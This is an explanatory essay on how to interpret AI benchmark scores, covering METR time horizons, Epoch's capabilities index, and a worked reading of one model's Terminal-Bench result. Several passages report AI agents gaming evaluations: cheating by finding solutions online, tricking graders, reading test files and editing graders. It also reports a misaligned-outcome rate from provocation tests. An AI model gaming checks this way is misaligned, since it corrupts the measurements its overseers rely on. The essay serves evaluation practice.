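*adjusted score = (score − score from guessing) ÷ (highest possible score − score from guessing)*

On a test with four options per question, a score of 80% becomes 73% after correcting for guessing. The first version of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard maths problems, had errors in 43% of the problems in its first three tiers and 40% of those in Tier 4. A perfect solver could therefore expect only 60% on the old Tier 4, so a score of 30% becomes 50% when rescaled to that maximum.

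If a model has several scores on a benchmark, such as for different levels of reasoning effort, the index uses the highest. It therefore favours models tested in many setups, as Epoch AI's Terminal-Bench leaderboard does. A model needs only four scores to be included, so some of the 264 positions are based on far less evidence than others.

An ECI point has no natural meaning, and a model with twice as many points isn't twice as capable. The index is more useful for tracking how fast models improve. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, Epoch AI estimates that leading models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025. These figures cover different periods and come from different versions of the index, so the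 difference between them is poor evidence that progress has sped up.

The index also can't show whether a model is good enough for a job. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra topped it in November 2026, when Hong tested them on Epoch AI's own work, and neither met the standard for an employee.

### What do the benchmarks have in common?

A single scale makes sense only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. They do, but this could have several explanations. The Oxford master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) examines the two usual ways of finding the abilities behind a set of scores and tries to improve on both.

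Social scientists use *factor models* to explain the correlations between many tests by a few hidden abilities. A factor model can go wrong if something else affects all the scores. If children aged 6 to 16 take tests of spelling, arithmetic and running, the three results will correlate strongly, mostly because older children do better at all of them. A careless analyst could mistake this effect of age for a general ability. Similarly, language models with more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, do better at almost everything, and Kearns finds that the main factor is a proxy for size.

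Computer scientists start from *scaling laws*, which predict a model's performance from its size. One variant, the observational scaling law, condenses a model's benchmark scores into a few summary numbers and uses them to predict its performance on other tasks. But it doesn't account for measurement error. The method counts a lucky result on one test as ability, so the summary numbers fit the known scores too closely and predict new ones less well.

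Kearns's *structured capabilities model* combines the two:

*size → abilities → scores, with measurement error*

In the new model, a language model's size influences its abilities, as in a scaling law, and those abilities produce its scores only approximately, as in a factor model. Kearns fitted this model, a factor model and an observational scaling law to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, including the many small tasks in BIG-Bench Hard. The new model fitted better than the factor model for its complexity, and the dominant factor that had stood in for size disappeared. It also predicted scores on held-out tasks, which were not used to estimate the abilities, more accurately than the observational scaling law did. The held-out result is more convincing than the better fit, because a flexible enough model can describe almost any set of scores it was fitted to.

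The method is difficult to apply to the strongest commercial models because their developers don't publish their size. Factors other than size can also raise many scores together. Developers train their models for some kinds of work much more than others, and benchmark builders tend to test the same kinds. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three metrics, concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted both fields, where a program can check the answers. Epoch AI saw no similar acceleration on another benchmark, WeirdML V2. That test's setup, without external tools, had not been a focus of recent training, but Epoch AI also had too little early data to be sure of detecting an acceleration there.

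Why one model is better than another at everything matters a great deal for predicting performance on untested work, though it hardly matters for choosing between the two. If the common factor reflects a broad ability, rising scores in maths and programming are a good sign for legal negotiation too, but they may not be if it mostly reflects shared training targets. Adding more benchmarks of the same kind doesn't help to decide between these explanations, because 20 programming tests may provide little more independent evidence than two or three.

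### Why points are not equal steps

In the example with models A, B and C, B is exactly as far above A as C is above B. On the easy benchmark, though, B scores 38 points more than A, and C scores only 10 more than B. On the hard one, those gaps are 22 and 46 points. A company could truthfully announce either that progress had slowed or that it had more than doubled, depending on which benchmark it reported.

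The same thing happens over time. If ability grows by one unit every few months, the score on the hard benchmark goes like this:

| Ability | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% | 98% |

Ability grew at a constant rate throughout, but progress seems to accelerate over the first four scores and stall over the last four. Faulty tasks make the apparent stall come earlier, as they probably did on SWE-bench Verified.

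The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. In September 2026, QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the revised version and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated. The revision explains little of this rise, since adjusting the first score for faulty problems only raises it to about 8%. Models clearly became much better at such problems. But the tier can no longer show how much better the next model is, and its scores will stay nearly flat even if models keep improving at mathematics.

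A saturated benchmark still provides information about level. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, argues that even a test that models solve completely on the day of its release is useful, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a specific list of what they can do. Burnham also points out that careful construction can delay saturation. GPQA, released in late 2023, before today's reasoning models, lasted about two years.

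MirrorCode, a newer benchmark, is designed to last longer by making the same kind of task harder and harder. The model has to rebuild a program without seeing its code, using only the manual and a runnable copy. The originals could range from ten lines of code to tens of millions. Tom Adamczewski, who developed the benchmark, expected it to be very hard, but models solved many of the early tasks before its release. They rebuilt one program of about 16,000 lines, which Adamczewski guesses would take an engineer without AI several weeks.

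Showing that progress has accelerated requires more assumptions about a scale than showing that progress has happened. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed assumes that a point near the top of the index represents as much progress as a point lower down. The estimate also depends on the comparison period. According to Infobae, METR notes that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

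### Measuring ability in hours

METR's time horizon tries to solve the problem of units by using one that everybody knows. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its success to the length of the task:

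*log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(task length)*

This is the earlier formula with task length in place of difficulty. The *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. If a model's curve passes through 80% for one-hour tasks and 20% for 16-hour tasks, its 50% horizon is four hours and its 80% horizon is one hour.

The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long a model can work alone, as people often assume. Models usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest.

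Lee gives time horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), so the horizon doubled roughly every five months for three years. The last model on METR's public chart is Claude Mythos Preview. METR added it in May 2026 and warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, puts the top of the chart at 16 hours for 50% success. At 80% success, the same model's horizon is about four hours.

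METR then needed harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports results from a new suite that includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker where the work calls for judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, for example, its staff found none of the designs useful. Even so, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises press coverage of the results.

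### How good is the hour as a unit?

METR's formula treats every doubling of a task's length as an equal step in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models by letting the relation between time and difficulty take whatever shape fitted best. Difficulty rose steadily with length except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 40 minutes, ten times GPT-4's, and most of that increase falls in the range where difficulty hardly rises. Nguyen and Fithian's version also predicted held-out results better than METR's did. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

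The human times are uncertain too, especially for long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes an enlarged suite with 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler recalculated the results under different assumptions about these times. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. But none of the assumptions changed the doubling time by more than 10%.

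The trend is more reliable than the level. If every human time is twice what it should be, every horizon is too, but the number of months it takes to double stays the same. Only an error that grows or shrinks with the length of the task can change the doubling time. METR may have introduced such an error by having its stronger professionals attempt the harder tasks, a possibility that ErnestScribbler raises and the available data can't rule out.

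Other critics think the tasks themselves are the problem. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that they are unrealistic and that the people who provided the times are a small and unrepresentative group. METR itself has listed many ways the tasks differ from real work, such as automatic scoring and the absence of other people. Witkin concludes that the chart is almost worthless as evidence about whether AI will soon replace workers. That goes too far, since a model that could do none of these tasks would not replace a programmer, but an hour on METR's chart isn't equivalent to an hour of work in a real job.

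Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar, and that the chart shows nothing about reliability. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and that a few faulty tasks could spoil the result. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at a similar rate, so METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow similarly, which is plausible, though nobody has measured it.

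The most concrete challenge comes from data on real research tasks inside AI companies, which Naam compares with horizons in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Models had an 80% success rate on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted for unclear tasks and broken tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. METR horizons estimated from ECI values are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap may arise because METR's professionals were new to each task, while experts who know the project might be up to ten times as fast. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four, which could come from the messiness of real work.

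The gap looks smaller at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Success in real research therefore seems to fall slowly as tasks get longer, and a model can fail many short tasks while finishing quite a few long ones. The kind of work matters as much as its length. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users, so a single horizon can't describe both kinds of work.

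The evidence is weaker for Naam's other claim, that real progress is much slower than the charts imply. The success rate on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October, and OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. If they started delegating harder ones, the figures understate the progress.

### Comparisons that hold up

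A comparison is most reliable when the errors affect both models equally, because they then largely cancel. A clock that is ten minutes fast can still show which of two trains left first, but if each train were timed by a clock with a different error, the order could be wrong. The setup therefore has to be the same for both models, or at least suit both equally well.

Comparing two models on the same benchmark never completely cancels the errors in their scores, because one model may have seen more of the test material or may suit the grader better. A small gap is therefore doubtful even when both models were tested in the same setup, but a large gap is usually too big for these differences to explain.

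A ranking is more credible when several benchmarks agree on it, provided they cover different subjects and come from different builders. If two models were equally good, one of them would lead on all of five independent benchmarks only 1 time in 16. Five Python programming tests are much weaker evidence, because the same training advantage can decide all of them.

Finally, the tasks should be neither too easy nor too hard for the models. The standard error hides this, because it gets smaller near the ceiling. With 198 tasks, it is 3.6 points for a score of 50% and 1.4 points for a score of 96%, which makes the higher score look more precise. Converted into ability, and assuming equally hard tasks, the error is

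*error in ability = 1 ÷ √(number of tasks × p × (1 − p))*

This gives 0.14 units at 50% and 0.36 units at 96%. The test is therefore about two and a half times less precise for the stronger model, even before accounting for faulty questions, which may cause most of its remaining mistakes.

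## How should a reader work through a published score?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with a 40-row table of scores. One score is 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which an agent uses a computer's command line to do tasks in areas such as software, science, security and media. A reader can work out how much to conclude from that number by going through the test in order.

### From a percentage to a claim

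It would be natural to think that Astra can do 57.9% of the tasks. But 57.9% of 66 tasks is 38.2 tasks, so the score must be an average over several attempts. If Astra attempted every task equally often, the smallest number that fits is five attempts each, with 191 successes out of 330. Terminal-Bench also uses five attempts to decide whether a task has become too easy to keep. At this point the strongest claim is:

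*In OpenAI's runs, about 58% of Astra's attempts at these tasks succeeded.*

OpenAI doesn't report a margin of error. Terminal-Bench's public leaderboard gives Astra a margin of ±2.8 points, which covers only variation between runs. If that is a 95% interval, it widens to roughly ±10 points when it also accounts for chance in which 66 tasks are in the test.

*On similar tasks, Astra would probably succeed in roughly half to two thirds of its attempts.*

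The reader has to look at the footnotes for the setup. The footnote for FrontierCode, another coding benchmark, quotes the extra instructions OpenAI gave Astra, which ask for clean code that a maintainer could merge. The Terminal-Bench row has no footnote, so only the general note applies. According to that note, each score is the highest at any effort setting, and OpenAI ran its models in its research environment or through its API, where results can differ slightly from those in ChatGPT.

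The benchmark fixes some of the other test conditions, including memory and an eight-hour limit per task. The leaderboard entry used the Codex scaffold at maximum effort, and running the model in a different product could change its score. On MBABench 2.0, a test of building financial models in spreadsheets, Astra passed 15.8% of 101 tasks in Codex and 7.9% in ChatGPT. The gap is only eight tasks, so chance may explain part of it.

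*At its best effort setting, working in a suitable agent for up to eight hours, Astra would probably succeed in roughly half to two thirds of its attempts at similar tasks.*

A reader should next check the benchmark for known faults. Terminal-Bench's maintainers made version 4.0 to repair version 3.0. They removed eight tasks, two of them because solutions were public, and fixed 19 others. These changes affected some models' scores much more than others. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 34.4% to 37.3%, while Claude Fable 5 rose from 33.8% to 44.5%, turning a near tie into a lead of about 7 points for Fable 5. A reader should therefore never compare scores from different versions.

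The repairs have continued with version 4.1, which Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* lists as having the same 66 tasks and updated graders. The maintainers change the middle digit of the version number when old attempts need regrading, for instance because a grader was too strict or an agent could trick it. This doesn't show how far Astra's 57.9% would move, but earlier repairs give an idea of the possible size. *Benchmarks as Software* found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, and fixing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but hardly changed their order.

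Agents had also cheated on version 2.0 by finding solutions on the internet, according to Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update*. The maintainers then began to require a record of the agent's actions for every successful attempt. The 58% is therefore provisional, and a difference of a few points shouldn't change anyone's decision.

### Who ran the test?

A reader can check several launch scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0 against the leaderboard. The developers' figures for Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 come from Anthropic's launch material, as reported in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The figures for the two Sonnet models come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026).

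| Model | Developer's score | Public leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 58.2% ± 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.4% | 64.8% ± 3.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.8% | 57.9% ± 3.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 70.6% | 61.8% ± 2.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.3% | 12.4% ± 3.1 |

Three of the five developers' scores are lower than the leaderboard's, so there is no sign that developers generally exaggerate. If both Astra results used five attempts per task, they differ by one attempt out of 330, which is almost too close for separate runs. OpenAI's table gives scores for GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash that match the leaderboard to the decimal, so those probably come from the same runs, and perhaps Astra's does too. OpenAI and Anthropic also help pay for the leaderboard's experiments.

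A better check is a result from Artificial Analysis, which ran the benchmark itself and got 60% for Astra, according to ASCII's *Anthropic「Claude Sonnet 5.5」発表、一部でOpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」上回る* (2026), a Japanese news report. A reader can trust that Astra's score doesn't depend much on who runs the test.

For Sonnet 5.5, however, Anthropic's 70.6% is 8.8 points above the leaderboard's figure and 6.6 points above the 64% that Artificial Analysis measured. Variation between runs is very unlikely to explain an 8.8-point gap on the same tasks.

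The model's safeguards are one possible cause. Help Net Security's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 gets faster without a price hike* (2026) reports that higher-risk cybersecurity requests go to the older Sonnet 5, and Terminal-Bench includes security tasks. If Anthropic tested the model without this fallback and the others tested it with the fallback, the others would get lower scores. The fallback would have to cause about six more failures to explain the whole gap, which seems like a lot. A different scaffold or a longer limit on replies could also have contributed.

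Something similar happened with Fable 5. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate it because even professional testers couldn't readily tell whether they were getting Fable 5 or a weaker model. On one benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%. Whatever the cause for Sonnet 5.5, most customers get the model with its safeguards on, so the outsiders' figures are probably the better guide for them.

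### How do the tasks differ from the reader's work?

Terminal-Bench tasks have written instructions and an automatic grader, and the agent never needs to click on anything or ask a colleague. The tasks are also unusually hard. The maintainers look for difficult tasks and removed two from version 4.0 because all the latest models had solved them in all five attempts. A company whose work resembles those two tasks could get far better results than 58%. A company that needs financial models in spreadsheets might do much worse, judging by MBABench.

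After this step, the percentage no longer belongs in the claim:

*Given clear instructions and enough time, Astra can finish many hard command-line jobs without help, but it also fails at many.*

That may seem like a small return for so much checking. But it is a remarkable ability, and all the evidence above supports it.

### Three readers of the same score

Someone choosing between Astra and Sonnet 5.5 might compare their launch pages and see Sonnet ahead by 12.7 points. On the leaderboard, Sonnet leads by 3.6 points, with a margin of error of about ±4 points from variation between runs alone. Artificial Analysis found a 4-point lead. Sonnet 5.5 is therefore probably a little better at these tasks, but not by enough to settle the choice.

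The price difference is much clearer. Assuming five attempts per task, the leaderboard's totals work out as follows:

| Model at maximum effort | Score | Cost of the whole run | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 61.8% | $7,300 | $36 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.2% | $3,300 | $17 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.2% | $600 | $3 |

The most useful result for this reader may be that a third model, GPT-6.1 Sol, matched Astra for less than a fifth of the cost. It therefore belongs on the shortlist, even though neither launch score would have drawn attention to it. The calculation leaves out the cost of failures, which matters more when a person has to clean up after them.

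Someone deciding whether to let Astra work unsupervised needs to know whether it keeps failing the same tasks, because they could then avoid giving it tasks like those. If we again treat the leaderboard's margin as a 95% interval, Astra's score varies between runs only about half as much as it would if Astra had a 58% chance of passing each task. Astra therefore probably fails many of the same tasks each time.

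On work this hard, unsupervised use would still be a bad idea for most purposes. With a score of 58%, it is worthwhile only if an undetected error does less than about 1.4 times as much harm as a success does good. For routine work, the score is no reason to either reject or trust Astra, because the benchmark leaves out tasks that are easy for current models.

This reader should also look at scores for conduct. OpenAI reports that Astra caused a misaligned outcome in 2.4% of computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, compared with 22% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a big improvement, but outsiders can't check the internal test, and 2.4% could still be too high for an agent with access to payments.

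The third reader wants to know whether a dangerous ability is absent, and a score of 58% is almost useless for that purpose. A failed attempt may only mean that the model refused or that its reply exceeded the length limit. The maintainers say these two causes account for most of the errors remaining in version 4.0. Astra refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, such as writing a program that exploits a known flaw, so testing it with its safeguards on would make it look less dangerous than it is.

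OpenAI therefore ran separate cybersecurity tests with the safeguards off. On ExploitBench, where a model turns known software flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100%. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new version from flaws found between June and August 2026, and Astra scored 39%. The drop may come from memorization of the older flaws, harder tasks in the new version, or both. The cause hardly matters for this reader, because 39% on newly found flaws is strong evidence that Astra has the ability. While working on the new version, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had known about.

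The third reader also needs a different metric. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. An attacker can usually try again, so the 99.2% figure is the relevant one. The person deciding about unsupervised use would instead want to know how many tasks Astra solved in all four attempts.

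Even a well-supported finding that a model lacks an ability can quickly go out of date. Anthropic released Sonnet 5 at the end of June 2026 and Sonnet 5.5 at the end of September, and the leaderboard score rose from 12.4% to 61.8% in those three months.

### What should publishers disclose?

Most buyers won't do this much detective work. Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 corporate technology chiefs in which outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. The audit trail that Ganhotra proposes would put the missing information next to the score. It would show:

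- how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed
- which unstated details the tests require, such as the name of a function
- what the publisher did to check for and limit leaks
- a second score on any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest
- how much uncertainty remains

NIST's draft guide on automated benchmark evaluations aims to make evaluation practice more consistent. Its statistical guide distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on similar questions, so a publisher should state which of the two its margin of error covers.

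Astra's Terminal-Bench score meets these standards fairly well, mostly because of the benchmark maintainers' work. They publish their reviews, their reasons for removing tasks and a change log for each task. They also mark their data with a string of characters as a request that developers keep it out of training. OpenAI's table doesn't include a margin of error, a leak check for this benchmark or a description of the scaffold.

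OpenAI reported its cybersecurity test results much better, publishing a cleaner second score of 39% next to the 100% even though this made the result less impressive. Earlier launches were vaguer. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI put an asterisk on the SWE-Bench Pro score in its GPT-5.5 launch and noted that labs had seen evidence of memorisation, and that Anthropic said in its Opus 4.7 release that its memorisation screens had flagged some problems. Readers can tell from such notes that some of the score is in doubt, but not how many points.

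Private benchmarks remain the weakest part. Eight of the 40 rows in Astra's table are labelled internal. Four of these include results for Claude models, an improvement on the GPT-5.5 launch that Ganhotra criticised, but outsiders still can't inspect the tasks.

Full disclosure is possible, at least for an independent tester. Epoch AI publishes its settings and nearly all of its test code, runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and shows the standard error. For most of its own tests, anyone can read the model's complete answers and see how the grader marked them. It blocks automated programs from accessing these records so that the records don't end up in training data. A company that has run the same test has such records too and could publish them with little extra work, unless the benchmark's owner forbids it.

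### Building a small private test

A reader with money at stake can also test the models on their own work. For example, an IT department that closed 2,000 support requests last year might want an agent to handle future ones. If staff choose the test tasks from memory, they will pick the interesting or frustrating ones. Taking every sixth request from the list gives 333 tasks in roughly the same proportions as the department's actual work, and avoids the need to reweight someone else's benchmark.

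The department should keep requests that are badly written and those where the correct response was to refuse or ask a question. It then has to restore the files to how they were before anyone dealt with the request, and remove the solution from anywhere the agent could find it.

Someone should write the grading rule before seeing any output, because a polished answer can persuade people to lower their standards. For a request to move customer records, the rule might be that every record is in the new system and nothing else has changed. Snorkel AI describes two good checks for the grader, which must give full marks to a known correct solution and zero for doing nothing. Snorkel AI also has agents try to cheat before it approves a task, since an agent may read the test files or edit the grader. People who grade the work shouldn't know which model produced it.

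Both models then attempt the same tasks, with the tools, safeguards and limits they would have in real use. One attempt at each of 300 tasks is better for choosing between the models than three attempts at each of 100, because more tasks reduce both kinds of error. Someone considering unsupervised use should also repeat some tasks ten or twenty times to see how consistent the results are.

The number of tasks needed depends on how often the models get different results. If *d* is the share of tasks that only one of them solves and *g* is the gap between their scores, then

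*tasks needed ≈ 7.85 × (d − g²) ÷ g²*

gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level.

| Tasks that only one model solves | To detect a 5-point gap | To detect a 10-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 306 | 71 |
| 20% | 620 | 149 |
| 30% | 934 | 228 |

In the first case, the models would differ on about 31 of the 306 tasks, and the better one would win about 23 of those and the other 8. The department's 333 tasks would be enough. But if the models differ on 20% of the tasks and the real gap is the 3.6 points from the leaderboard, the department would need about 1,200 tasks. When a gap is that hard to find, buying the cheaper model is usually sensible.

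Many teams can manage a test of only 40 tasks. Suppose two models differ on eight of them and one model wins seven of those eight. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 7% of the time, so even this result isn't conclusive. The test is still worth running because it can rule out a very poor model in an afternoon, and reading the 40 results closely shows what kinds of mistakes a model makes and whether its users would notice them.

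A private test of 40 tasks will almost certainly miss an error that happens once in a thousand requests, even one that would delete a customer's records. The test also doesn't measure how much time staff will spend writing instructions and checking results, unless they do the tasks with the model and somebody times them. If the developer updates the model or redirects more requests to an older one, the department has to run the test again, and it should keep some tasks that it has never sent to any provider.

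Requests that staff haven't made yet are the hardest to sample. Last year's requests include only problems that people thought the IT department could solve. Once an agent answers within minutes, staff will send it requests they would never have bothered a colleague with, and none of those are among the 333 tasks.
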